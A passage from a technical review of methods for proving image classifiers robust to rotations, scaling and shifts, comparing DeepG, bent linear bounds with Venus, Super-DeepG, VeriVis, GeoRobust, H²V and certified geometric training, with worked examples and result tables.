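For each pixel, the ideal lower line stays below the curve everywhere and leaves the smallest average gap. If $B$ is the parameter range and $V$ its size, this means minimising

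$$L(w,b)=\frac1V\int_B\big(G(\kappa)-w^{T}\kappa-b\big)\,d\kappa$$

subject to $w^{T}\kappa+b\le G(\kappa)$ for every $\kappa$ in $B$. Nobody can solve this directly, because it has infinitely many constraints and the integral has no convenient formula. DeepG approximates the solution in three steps, and repeats them with the signs reversed for the upper line.

**Sample and fit.** DeepG draws $N$ random parameter values, computes the pixel's value at each, and looks for the line with the smallest average gap that lies on or below all of these points. This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it exactly. Balunović and colleagues follow one pixel of a handwritten digit for angles $\varphi$ between 0 and $\pi/4$ radians (45°):

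| Angle (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fitted line, $1.07-0.9\varphi$ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The line touches the first and last points and runs below the other three. It is not yet a valid lower bound, because its height at an angle of 0 is 1.07 and no pixel value exceeds 1.

**Bound the largest violation.** The violation at $\kappa$ is the height of the line above the curve, $f(\kappa)=w^{T}\kappa+b-G(\kappa)$. More samples could only give a lower limit on its maximum, so DeepG also uses a Lipschitz constant. On a box of parameters with corners $h^l$ and $h^u$, every value satisfies

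$$f(\kappa)\;\le\;f\Big(\frac{h^l+h^u}{2}\Big)+\frac12\,|\nabla f|^{T}(h^u-h^l)$$

where $|\nabla f|$ is a proven upper limit on the size of each partial derivative inside the box. DeepG obtains this limit by carrying intervals through the calculation of the derivative. Suppose, for instance, that a box is 0.1 radians wide, that $f$ is 0.02 at its centre, and that the slope never exceeds 2. Then $f$ is at most $0.02+2\times0.05=0.12$ anywhere in the box.

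A single limit over the whole range would be far too loose, so DeepG uses branch and bound. It repeatedly splits the box with the highest limit into smaller boxes and computes their limits. It discards any box whose limit is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$ above the largest violation found so far, and stops when no boxes are left. To reduce the work, DeepG searches only one face of a box if a partial derivative provably keeps the same sign throughout the box, because the maximum must lie on that face. It also splits each box along the side where $f$ could change the most, which isn't always the longest side.

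**Shift the line.** In the example, with $\varepsilon=0.02$, the search finds a violation of 0.08 and proves that the maximum violation is at most 0.10. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives $0.97-0.9\varphi$, which lies below the curve at every angle in the range. The samples affect only how tight this bound is. If they missed a deep dip in the curve, the second step would find it and the line would move further down.

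### What "asymptotically optimal" means

Balunović and colleagues prove that the lines approach the best possible ones as the number of samples grows. If $(w^*,b^*)$ is the ideal lower line, then for every $\delta>0$ there is a sample size beyond which

$$|L(w,b)-L(w^*,b^*)|<\delta+\varepsilon$$

with high probability. The probability concerns only tightness, since the bound is valid whatever the samples.

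The theorem compares DeepG's lines with other single lines, for each pixel separately. It doesn't guarantee a tight enclosure of the curve. In the tent example, the optimal pair of lines still encloses as much area as the interval.

In practice DeepG needs few samples. Balunović and colleagues varied the settings for rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling of up to 5%:

| Samples | Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Average gap between the lines | Images certified | Time to compute the bounds |
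|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 added 42 percentage points and took an extra tenth of a second. The last two rows together added less than two points and took almost 40 times as long.

### What DeepG certified

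DeepG passes its lines to DeepPoly, a verifier that carries one lower and one upper line for each value through the network. The MNIST networks had three layers and 9,618 neurons, and the CIFAR10 networks had four layers and 45,216 neurons. Balunović and colleagues drew 100 test images for each experiment. They calculated the certified share using only the images that the network classified correctly before transformation. The times in the last column are from Yang and colleagues, who reran DeepG on a newer machine.

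| Allowed transformations, up to the stated limit in each direction | Intervals | DeepG | DeepG, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% | 19 s |
| MNIST: translation 2 pixels, both axes | 0.0% | 77.0% | 368 s |
| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0.0% | 34.0% | 155 s |
| MNIST: shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 1.0% | 72.0% | 72 s |
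| CIFAR10: rotation 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% | 78 s |
| CIFAR10: rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 0.0% | 54.2% | 19 s |
| CIFAR10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 0.0% | 54.4% | 163 s |

Certified accuracy is lower than these shares. For CIFAR10 rotations, the network classified 74 of the 100 images correctly and DeepG certified 65 of them, so certified accuracy was 65%. In the third row, no failures appeared in 100 random transformations of each image, but DeepG certified only 34%. Most of the other images may well be robust too, though 100 random draws cover a four-parameter space sparsely.

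These results also depend on training. The networks were trained on randomly transformed images and with $\ell_\infty$ training against small pixel changes. For the translation task on MNIST, DeepG certified 12.0% of images for a network with standard training, 46.5% with random translations alone, 20.2% with $\ell_\infty$ training alone and 77.0% with both. $\ell_\infty$ training helps because, even when the transformation parameters are fixed, the bounds let each pixel vary independently between its two lines, which resembles pixel noise.

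DeepG also worked on two larger CIFAR10 networks, for rotations of up to 2°. On ResNet-Tiny, which has 312,000 neurons and a clean accuracy of 83.8%, it certified 91.1% of the correctly classified images, while intervals certified 1.3%. On ResNet-18, which has 558,000 neurons, DeepG certified 82.2% and intervals certified 77.8%. But ResNet-18 was trained with a form of certified training that suits interval bounds. Its clean accuracy was only 40.2%, so DeepG certified about a third of all images. The verifier took 528 seconds per image on ResNet-Tiny and 1,652 on ResNet-18.

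### Bending the bounds

Batten and colleagues kept DeepG's three steps but replaced each single line with a bent one. Choosing the bends and the lines together is a hard optimisation problem, so they fix the bends first. They divide the parameter range into $q$ parts and solve one small linear program for each. Each program minimises the average gap over the samples in its own part, but its line must stay on the correct side of every sample in the whole range. Otherwise the lines would cross the curve elsewhere, and their maximum or minimum would no longer bound it.

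They prove that this gives the best bent bound if the division is right, and a worse bound otherwise. Their experiments use two segments, divided at the sample where a single line is furthest from the curve. The implementation appears to bend only one of the two bounds for each pixel and keep a single line for the other. This loses nothing for a curve like the tent, because only its upper bound benefits from a bend.

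Neither the bent bound nor the pixel's curve has a derivative at its kinks, which complicates the Lipschitz step. Batten and colleagues prove that the largest slope where the derivative exists is still a valid Lipschitz constant. They bound the slope separately in each grid square that the source position can reach and take the largest result. They need to check each segment only over its own part of the range, so the step takes about as long as for a single line.

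A bend saves the most area when the curve has one sharp peak or dip. On MNIST, the relative saving grew with the angle for rotations of up to 15°. For scaling, however, it was largest at a magnification of 1.25 and then declined, because the curves acquired too many turns for two segments to follow.

### Why bent bounds need another verifier

A verifier such as DeepPoly stores one lower and one upper line for each value, so given two upper lines for a pixel, it would have to discard one. Batten and colleagues therefore use Venus, which turns the verification problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The layers' weights become linear equations, each ReLU that could be either on or off gets a variable that is 0 or 1, and each extra line for a pixel adds one inequality.

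The solver then searches the combinations of these 0-or-1 variables, so it can decide cases that a single pass of DeepPoly cannot. But each ReLU with such a variable can double the number of combinations, so the search may run out of time.

The abstract claims that the method "resolves up to 32% more verification cases than present approaches". That figure matches the result of a test on 50 MNIST images with a small network of two convolutional layers. Each image got one enclosure for the whole, unsplit parameter range and 30 minutes of computing time. The Venus verifier checked both kinds of bound.

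| Allowed change | Proved, single lines | Proved, bent lines | Time, single lines | Time, bent lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% | 1,447 s | 1,044 s |
| Shearing, 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 1,548 s | 1,044 s |
| Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 1,750 s | 1,663 s |
| Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 1,767 s | 1,397 s |

The largest increases, for shearing and translation, were 32 percentage points, or 16 images. Bent bounds have more constraints, but they still reduced the average time because the solver more often found a proof before the time limit.

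Bending the bounds made little difference for a fully connected network with two layers of 256 ReLUs. That network is so fragile that the test used only small ranges, over which the curves are nearly straight. For a fully connected network with six such layers, hardly any proofs succeeded, but for scaling, bent bounds raised the share of images with a counterexample from 24% to 78%.

Some of the reported counterexamples must be false, however. Under shearing, with single lines as bounds, the two-layer network was proved robust on 20% of images and had counterexamples on the other 80%. With bent lines, the figures were 26% and 74%. If both runs used the same 50 images, at least three had a counterexample in the first run and a proof in the second. A sound proof rules out any real failure, so those counterexamples were images that lay inside the looser enclosure but that no shearing can produce.

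Bending helps much less once the range has been split. Batten and colleagues repeated two of DeepG's experiments with the range cut into smaller pieces, ten for the MNIST task and four for the CIFAR10 task:

| Task | DeepG | Single lines with Venus | Bent lines with Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 87.8% | 90.8% (37.9 s) | 92.9% (28.3 s) |
| CIFAR10, rotation 2° and shearing 2% | 54.2% | 65.0% (239.5 s) | 66.0% (204.9 s) |

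Batten and colleagues describe the MNIST pieces as 3° wide, while Cohen and colleagues list them as 6°, which matches dividing the range from −30° to 30° into ten pieces. On CIFAR10, replacing DeepPoly with Venus accounts for nearly all of the improvement over DeepG, and bending the lines added one point. Venus also received each pixel's minimum and maximum alongside the lines, which tightened the enclosure slightly.

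Batten and colleagues argue for wide pieces because each extra piece requires another verifier run, which is slow with a solver like Venus. That argument weakens if both the bounds and the verifier become much faster.

### Super-DeepG

Cohen and colleagues designed Super-DeepG, released in April 2026, to make DeepG's bounds fast enough to compute for many narrow pieces. It keeps DeepG's single lines but replaces the two slow parts, the linear program for every pixel and the step-by-step search for the largest violation, with fixed formulas that a graphics processor (GPU) can evaluate for all pixels at once.

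The first formula relies on the fact that the best lower line always touches at least one sample. If it touched none, one could raise it slightly and reduce the average gap. So one can try each sample $\theta_p$ in turn and ask which slopes $A$ keep a line through that point below all the others. They satisfy

$$\max_{\theta_k<\theta_p}\frac{G(\theta_p)-G(\theta_k)}{\theta_p-\theta_k}\;\le\;A\;\le\;\min_{\theta_k>\theta_p}\frac{G(\theta_k)-G(\theta_p)}{\theta_k-\theta_p}$$

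The average gap changes linearly with $A$, so the best slope is at one end of this range. It is the upper end if $\theta_p$ lies to the left of the average sample, and the lower end if it lies to the right. (The paper's formula swaps these two cases, apparently by mistake.) After trying every sample, one keeps the line with the smallest average gap.

This works on DeepG's example pixel. The slopes from the first sample, at 0.1 radians, to the other four are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. The line through (0.1, 0.98) with the smallest slope, −0.9, is $1.07-0.9\varphi$, which the linear program also found.

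For the violation, Super-DeepG cuts the range into $N$ equal cells and evaluates the gap between curve and line at the centre of each. If $\mathcal L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the gap, the gap can't fall below

$$\min_i\,\big(\text{gap at the centre of cell } i\big)\;-\;\frac{\mathcal L\,|\overline\theta-\underline\theta|}{2N}$$

where $\underline\theta$ and $\overline\theta$ are the ends of the range. If this number is negative, the line moves down by that amount. To match DeepG's tolerance $\varepsilon$, one needs $N\ge\mathcal L\,|\overline\theta-\underline\theta|/(2\varepsilon)$. For one MNIST setting, with a Lipschitz constant of 29, pieces 1° wide and a tolerance of 0.001, this comes to about 250 cells. DeepG's search would probably evaluate fewer points, because it refines only the boxes that matter, but each refinement has to wait for the one before. Super-DeepG evaluates all its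 cells at once.

### How much faster is it?

Cohen and colleagues compared the two systems on DeepG's own networks, using the first 100 test images. The percentages are certified accuracies.

| Transformation and range | Width of each piece | DeepG | Super-DeepG | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
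| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86% | 86% | 48 s | 1.14 s |
| MNIST, translation ±1 pixel, both axes | 0.2 pixels | 98% | 98% | 461 s | 1.34 s |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 69% | 75% | 248 s | 0.83 s |
| CIFAR10, shearing ±2% | 2% | 69% | 69% | 278 s | 0.71 s |

The first row gives the paper's headline speed-up of 526 times. Part of that comes from hardware, since Cohen and colleagues ran Super-DeepG on a GPU and DeepG, which doesn't support one in their setup, on a 20-core processor. They acknowledge that their DeepG times are slower than the original ones. For CIFAR10 rotations of up to 10°, they measured 2,390 seconds per image for DeepG, while Yang and colleagues measured 78 with the same 65% certified. Super-DeepG took 7.58 seconds, which is about 10 times faster than Yang and colleagues' DeepG time. Its faster setting, which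 fits the lines to only 10 samples, took 1.90 seconds without losing accuracy, or about 40 times faster. The two studies may have used different settings for DeepG, so neither ratio is exact.

Narrower pieces also increased the share of images certified more than bent bounds did. With pieces of 6°, bent bounds certified 91% of the MNIST images under rotations of up to 30°, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. With pieces of 1°, Super-DeepG certified 98%, which was every image that the network classified correctly, in 0.40 seconds. The published time for the bent bounds was 28.3 seconds, but on different hardware, because Cohen and colleagues could not run that code.

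Narrowing the pieces tightens straight-line bounds faster than intervals. Over a piece of width $h$, a smooth curve deviates from a straight line by an amount proportional to $h^2$, while the interval that contains the curve has a width proportional to $h$. Pieces ten times narrower therefore make intervals about ten times tighter and straight-line bounds about a hundred times tighter. The hundredfold gain doesn't hold in pieces where the curve has a kink, but most narrow pieces have none.

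The comparison with Yang and colleagues' faster interval method fits this reasoning. On a CIFAR10 network they had trained for interval bounds, both methods certified 63% of images in about a second each, but the interval method needed pieces of 0.0002°, while Super-DeepG could use larger pieces of 0.0125°. On DeepG's CIFAR10 network, which had no such training, the interval method stopped improving at 23%, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

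### What limits the scale

The largest images in Cohen and colleagues' experiments come from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The network had five convolutional and two fully connected layers. It received no special training for geometric robustness and classified 59 of the 100 test images correctly.

| Range | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±5° | 18% | 3.73 s |
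| Scaling ±2% | 36% | 4.34 s |
| Shearing ±2% | 48% | 3.16 s |

The rotation result required dividing the range of angles into pieces of 0.02°, or 500 pieces per image. Larger networks tend to need narrower pieces because slack in the enclosure grows as it passes through the layers. Each piece requires a separate pass through the network.

The number of transformation parameters is a harder limit. With $d$ parameters and $N$ cells for each, Super-DeepG's grid has $N^d$ cells. At 250 cells per parameter, a translation needs 62,500 cells for each pixel and piece, and a combination of four parameters would need almost four billion. The number of pieces multiplies in the same way. Cohen and colleagues tested only single transformations, and only translation had two parameters. DeepG's slower search concentrates on the boxes that matter and has handled combinations of five parameters, though only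 over very small ranges. Durand and colleagues also apply Lipschitz optimisation to changes of perspective, which add further parameters.

For large networks, the network verifier takes most of the time. In DeepG's experiments on the two ResNets, computing the enclosures took about 25 seconds per image on average, while the verifier took 528 seconds on one network and 1,652 on the other. A faster way to compute the enclosures would therefore have saved less than 5% of the total time.

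## Can a large network be checked by searching the transformation parameters?

One can avoid the slow step of pushing bounds through a large network's layers by treating the network as a black box, which means running it on transformed images and looking only at the scores. The quantity of interest is the margin, the lead of the correct class $y$ over its closest rival:

$$m(\theta)=f_y\big(T(x,\theta)\big)-\max_{j\ne y}f_j\big(T(x,\theta)\big)$$

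The network is robust at $x$ if $m$ is positive for every $\theta$ in the allowed range. $m$ depends on only a few numbers, such as an angle, a scale factor and two shifts, however many neurons the network has. But we can evaluate $m$ at only finitely many points, and it is hard to show from these that $m$ is positive over the whole range.

### Trying every distinct image

VeriVis, which Pei and colleagues describe in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, makes the number of possible images finite. It moves each pixel to the nearest grid position instead of interpolating, so a small enough change of angle leaves the image unchanged. When an image is rotated by $\varphi$, a pixel 100 steps to the right of the centre rises by $100\sin\varphi$ steps. Between 0° and 2°, its rounded position changes only at 0.29°, 0.86° and 1.43°. VeriVis collects these critical angles for all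 pixels and runs the network once for each distinct image.

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has at most 95,496 critical angles between −2° and 2°. (The paper's introduction gives this number for 299 × 299 pixels, but its table lists 225,552 for that size.) On VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, VeriVis took 5 seconds per image for brightness, 12 minutes for rotation and 31 minutes for shearing of up to 1%. It also works on commercial image-recognition services whose networks are secret.

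VeriVis gives a complete check for images made by rounding, because it either finds a failure or tries every possibility. It doesn't cover bilinear interpolation, where pixel values change continuously with the angle. Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the brightness offsets that caused failures, so trying every possibility mattered, and VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failures as a gradient search.

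The search takes too long when transformations are combined, because the numbers of critical values multiply. Scaling by up to 1% has 244,036 critical values, so combining it with the rotations above gives about 23 billion images. At VGG-19's 5.9 milliseconds per image, checking one photograph would take more than four years.

### What a limit on the slope adds

A Lipschitz constant lets each evaluation cover the parameters around it as well. The margin has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for all allowed $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

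$$|m(\theta)-m(\theta')|\le L\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

Suppose someone tests angles 0.5° apart and the smallest margin is 0.8. No angle is more than 0.25° from a tested one. If the margin changes by at most 2 per degree, it can drop by at most 0.5 in between, so it is at least 0.3 everywhere. If it can change by 4 per degree, it can drop by 1.0, so the samples don't guarantee that it stays positive. Testing angles 0.3° apart would then be enough if the new margins are also at least 0.8.

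Proving a value of $L$ requires limits on how fast the pixels change with the parameters and how fast the scores change with the pixels. The first limit follows from the interpolation formula, and Batten and colleagues use such limits to bound each pixel. But they can be very loose. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that a pixel changes by at most the image's width plus its height per unit of scale factor. For a 224 × 224 image, this limit is 448, so it allows a 10% enlargement to change a pixel by 44.8, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

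The second limit is harder to obtain. Computing a network's smallest Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, and limits that are easier to compute and hold for all inputs tend to be far too large. A limit for one small box of inputs can be much lower. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) computes a proven limit of this kind by carrying intervals through the network's derivatives. However, the method needs access to the weights and works through the network layer by layer, which a black-box method is meant to avoid.

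### Searching without a known constant

GeoRobust, a tool by Wang and colleagues, requires only that some Lipschitz constant exists. It adapts DIRECT, a 1993 optimisation algorithm that searches for a function's lowest value without needing the constant's value. GeoRobust rescales the parameter ranges to a cube with sides of length 1 and evaluates the margin at the centre. It then cuts the cube into thirds along its longest sides, evaluates the margin at the centres of the new boxes, and chooses which boxes to cut next.

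If the constant were $K$, the margin in a box with centre $c$ could fall to about $m(c)-K\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is half the length of the box's longest side. DIRECT chooses a box if some positive $K$ makes this value the lowest of all the boxes. For example, suppose a small box has a margin of 0.4 and $\sigma=1/18$, and a large one has a margin of 0.9 and $\sigma=1/6$. The small box has the lower value when $K=1$ (0.34 against 0.73), and the large box does when $K=9$ (−0.6 against −0.1), so DIRECT divides both. It therefore refines the region with the lowest margin found so far while still exploring the rest. DIRECT takes only the best box of each size, whereas GeoRobust can take several, because a GPU can evaluate many images at once.

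The search stops when it reaches its limit on iterations or evaluations, or when it has no box left to cut. Proving that the margin is positive does not stop it. In their ImageNet benchmark, Wang and colleagues allowed 150 iterations, 3,000 evaluations and six cuts along each parameter.

They do prove that the search converges. With $n$ parameters, the gap between the lowest margin found after $T$ iterations and the true minimum is less than

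$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}$$

where $K$ is now the true Lipschitz constant on the rescaled cube. For four parameters and 150 iterations the limit is $0.285K$, and halving it takes about 16 times as many iterations. Since nobody knows $K$, the theorem doesn't tell the user when the search has gone far enough.

### How robust were the ImageNet models?

GeoRobust finds failures efficiently. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet50 network under rotations of up to 20°, scaling of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction. GeoRobust left 46% of the images correctly classified, using an average of 1,295 evaluations and 4.5 seconds per image. A grid search also left 46% but needed 100,000 evaluations and 251 seconds. A random search with 8,000 draws left 49%.

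They then ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers with the same ranges. The table gives accuracies in percent for ten of them. ViT, Swin and BEiT are vision transformers, and the others are convolutional networks.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Clean | Worst transformation found | Reported as verified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 22 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 3.1 s |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 78.4 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 4.8 s |
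| Wide ResNet50 | 69 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 6.0 s |
| ResNet101 | 45 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 5.8 s |
| ResNet152 | 60 | 79.4 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 7.3 s |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 3.3 s |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4 | 41.2 | 34.2 | 5.0 s |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4 | 49.2 | 40.2 | 10.4 s |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2 | 34.6 | 13.2 | 5.4 s |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6 | 65.6 | 58.2 | 10.5 s |

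Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more weights are more robust, and that adding layers helps more than widening them, but the evidence is mixed. The two smaller ViT models have nearly the same number of weights, but their accuracies under the worst transformation found differ by 18 points. Increasing a ResNet's depth from 50 layers to 101 or 152 hardly changed this accuracy. The models also differ in design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

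The benchmark results match earlier findings that training against small pixel changes does little for geometric robustness. An adversarially trained version of another network, Inception v3, scored 30.6% under the worst transformation found, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary version.

### Why an estimated slope is not a proof

The "verified" column depends on a constant that GeoRobust estimates from its own evaluations. It divides each difference in margin between neighbouring points by their distance and keeps the largest slope, $\hat K$. It then takes the box with the lowest margin found, with centre $c_o$ and side lengths $d_1,\dots,d_n$, and computes

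$$m^*=m(c_o)-\hat K\cdot\tfrac12\sum_i d_i$$

An image counts as verified if $m^*$ is positive. But a slope measured between two points is at most the true Lipschitz constant and may be far below it. Suppose the margins at 3°, 3.5° and 4° are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The steepest measured slope is 0.2 per degree, and at that slope the margin would stay above 0.75. But if the margin can change by 4 per degree, it could fall to −0.15 between 3° and 3.5° and return to 0.9 by the next sample.

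The formula also covers only the box around the lowest margin found. Suppose that box has a margin of 0.8 and extends 0.05° either way, and that the true constant is 4 per degree. Then $m^*$ is 0.6 even with the correct constant, but another box with a margin of 1.0 that extends 0.5° either way could contain a margin of −1.0. Wang and colleagues state that the bound requires the chosen box to contain the global minimum, which GeoRobust cannot confirm when it stops. The slope must also be large enough within that box.

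In the experiments with GeoRobust, the estimated lower bound still moved whenever the search found a steeper slope, even after the lowest margin had settled. A proven lower bound stays valid however long the search continues.

Wang and colleagues tested rotation and scaling separately on MNIST and CIFAR10. In all five settings, GeoRobust verified exactly the same share of images as survived a dense grid search of 2,000 points. For CIFAR10 rotations of up to 30°, both figures were 66.4%. Wang and colleagues treat the grid as the ground truth, but it can also miss narrow failures. The agreement is good evidence that large errors are rare with one parameter, but weaker evidence for the four-parameter benchmark.

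A proof with a known constant also covers the parameter values between the samples. Validation with an estimated constant is sound only if the estimate is at least as large as the true constant wherever the bound relies on it, and black-box evaluations alone can't establish that. The estimate also has no known probability of error, unlike a certificate from randomized smoothing. VeriVis avoids these problems because rounding leaves it finitely many images to test.

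### One curve through all the parameters

In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) present H²V, a method that searches along a single line even when there are several parameters. The method uses a Hilbert curve, a path that passes through every point of a square or a higher-dimensional cube.

*Using Space-Filling Curves and Fractals to Reveal Spatial and Temporal Patterns* (2025) explains the construction for a square. It starts with three connected line segments in the shape of the letter Π. The next step divides the square into four, puts a smaller copy of the shape in each quarter, rotates some of them by 90° and joins them end to end. Repeating this makes the path denser, and in the limit it reaches every point in the square. If $h(t)$ is the point reached at position $t$ between 0 and 1, the margin becomes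 a function of one number, $g(t)=m(h(t))$.

The price is that $g$ generally has no Lipschitz constant, even if $m$ has one. When the path has visited $4^k$ small squares, each has sides of length $2^{-k}$. Moving $4^{-k}$ along the curve therefore moves the parameters by about $2^{-k}$, which is $2^k$ times as far, and this ratio grows without limit. But $2^{-k}$ is the square root of $4^{-k}$, so a weaker condition still holds. A function is Hölder continuous with constant $H$ and exponent $p$, where $0<p\le1$, if

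$$|g(s)-g(t)|\le H\,|s-t|^{p}$$

Lipschitz continuity is Hölder continuity with exponent $p=1$. A Hilbert curve through $n$ parameters has exponent $1/n$, and *A fault-tolerant domain decomposition method based on space-filling curves* (2021) notes that no space-filling curve can have a larger one.

A sampled margin $g(t_i)$ then guarantees a margin of at least $g(t_i)-H|t-t_i|^{1/n}$ at position $t$. Suppose every sampled margin is at least 0.8 and $H$ is 4. Evenly spaced samples prove robustness if every position is less than $0.2^n$ from the nearest sample. That takes 3 samples for one parameter, 13 for two and 313 for four. The curve simplifies organising the search, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. An adaptive search can use fewer samples where the margin is large.

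H²V also estimates its constant $H$, refining the value as the search proceeds. *Deterministic global optimization using space-filling curves* (2015) explains that such methods search slowly if the constant is too large and can miss the true minimum if it is too small.

Zhang and colleagues applied H²V to ImageNet networks from ResNet34 to ResNet152 and to vision transformers. They also report the first validation of large video classifiers against geometric changes, using long frame sequences from the Kinetics and UCF101 datasets.

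The H²V paper acknowledges that Hölder optimisation can in theory settle on a local minimum and so declare a fragile network robust. It says current methods share this risk. DeepG does not, because it bounds every pixel and every layer. According to the paper, H²V is provably sound under certain conditions, and adjustments to the search reduce the risk outside them. The paper reports no incorrect results on a large set of cases from *SoundnessBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing whether verifiers are sound, and from VNN-COMP, the international competition for network verifiers.

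That record supports using H²V to screen large networks that no bound-based verifier can handle, but it can't replace the soundness conditions. A false "robust" verdict can be detected only if someone already knows of a failure or finds one. Even 300 correct verdicts in a row on randomly chosen cases would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. Benchmark cases also aren't a random sample of the photographs and networks users will want to check.

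## Can a network be trained so that the proof succeeds?

Certified training adjusts the network's weights, rather than the verifier, until bounds that are fast to compute are tight enough to prove robustness. These bounds usually come from interval bound propagation (IBP).

### Why a robust network can resist proof

Yang and colleagues trained an MNIST network on randomly shifted digits with small adversarial pixel changes. It classified 99.4% of the unmodified digits correctly, but interval bounds certified none of them against shifts of up to 2 pixels. DeepG, which bounds each pixel with straight lines, certified 77% for a network trained in much the same way. Loose bounds, rather than fragile predictions, therefore probably caused most of the failed proofs.

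A small example shows how weights can cause this. Suppose two neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ always have the same value $t$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One network outputs $10h_1-9h_2$, and another outputs $0.5h_1+0.5h_2$. Both outputs equal $t$, so no attack can distinguish the networks. But IBP treats the two neurons as independent, so it bounds the first output between −1.4 and 2.4, and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. Ordinary training does not favour the second network, because its loss depends only on the outputs.

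Certified training puts the bounds themselves into the loss. Let $\hat f(x,B)$ be the worst-case scores for image $x$ over the parameter range $B$: the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. Cross-entropy falls as the correct score rises and grows with the other scores, so

$$\max_{\theta\in B}\ell\big(f(T(x,\theta)),y\big)\;\le\;\ell\big(\hat f(x,B),y\big)$$

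Worst-of-$k$ training minimises an estimate of the left side that can be too low, while certified training minimises the right side, which is an upper bound on the left side.

For example, if the correct class scores between 2 and 5, a second class between −1 and 1, and a third between 0 and 3, the worst-case scores are 2, 1 and 3. Their cross-entropy is 1.41, compared with 0.15 for the scores at the interval midpoints. A single image may not be able to produce all three worst-case scores. The bounds have gradients with respect to the weights, so training can reduce the worst-case loss in the usual way.

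### Certified Geometric Training

Yang and colleagues call their method Certified Geometric Training (CGT). Parameter splitting divides the range $B$ into $K$ pieces $B_1,\dots,B_K$, and ideally the loss would include all of them:

$$L_{\text{ideal}}=\kappa\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1-\kappa}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(\hat f(x,B_k),y\big)$$

The weight $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, balances clean accuracy against provability. This loss is far too slow to compute. For CIFAR10 rotations of up to 10°, CGT trains with pieces 0.001° wide, so the sum would have 20,000 terms per image at every training step.

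CGT instead draws one random parameter $\theta$ from the range for each batch of images and bounds the network over a small interval around it:

$$L=\kappa\,\ell\big(f(T(x,\theta)),y\big)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat f(x,[\theta-\nu,\,\theta+\nu]),\,y\big)$$

The first term is now ordinary random augmentation. Each transformation parameter has its own half-width $\nu$. Over many batches, the intervals cover the whole range.

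CGT uses only cross-entropy for the first 30 of 120 passes through CIFAR10, before introducing this loss. Over the next 60 passes, $\nu$ grows from 0 to its final size while $\kappa$ falls from 1 to 0.5. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) describes a similar schedule for pixel noise, in which the noise limit increases gradually to stabilise training.

Like random augmentation, both losses average over the range, so a few failures barely affect them, even though one failure is enough to prevent certification. Sampling a single interval also adds noise.

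*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) measured how sampling affects certified accuracy in a related problem, where an attacker can repaint a small square anywhere in the image. For 2 × 2 squares on MNIST, training on the bounds for every position gave a certified accuracy of 91.4–91.6% across three networks. Training on one random position gave 81.9–84.3%, ten random positions gave 87.3–88.1%, and ten positions chosen with guidance gave 88.5–89.4%. Sampling ten positions made training roughly 50 to 160 times faster than using all of them, so some loss of certified accuracy may be acceptable. CGT might similarly benefit from several intervals per step, or from intervals centred on difficult angles.

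### The Fast Geometric Verifier

Even one interval per step requires bounds on the transformed pixels. Earlier verifiers computed these too slowly for training, partly because each pixel draws on a different set of source pixels, and GPUs work best when they perform the same operation everywhere. Yang and colleagues' Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) solves this by separating the interpolation weights from the image. If $p$ is a position in the new image and $q$ a position in the old one, then

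$$x'(p)=\sum_q w_{pq}(\theta)\,x(q)$$

The weights $w_{pq}$ depend on the transformation and the image size, but not on any pixel value. FGV therefore computes an interval for each weight once and reuses it for every image and colour channel in the batch:

1. It finds an interval for the source coordinates of every pixel at once.
2. It computes an interval for the weight of every pair $(p,q)$.
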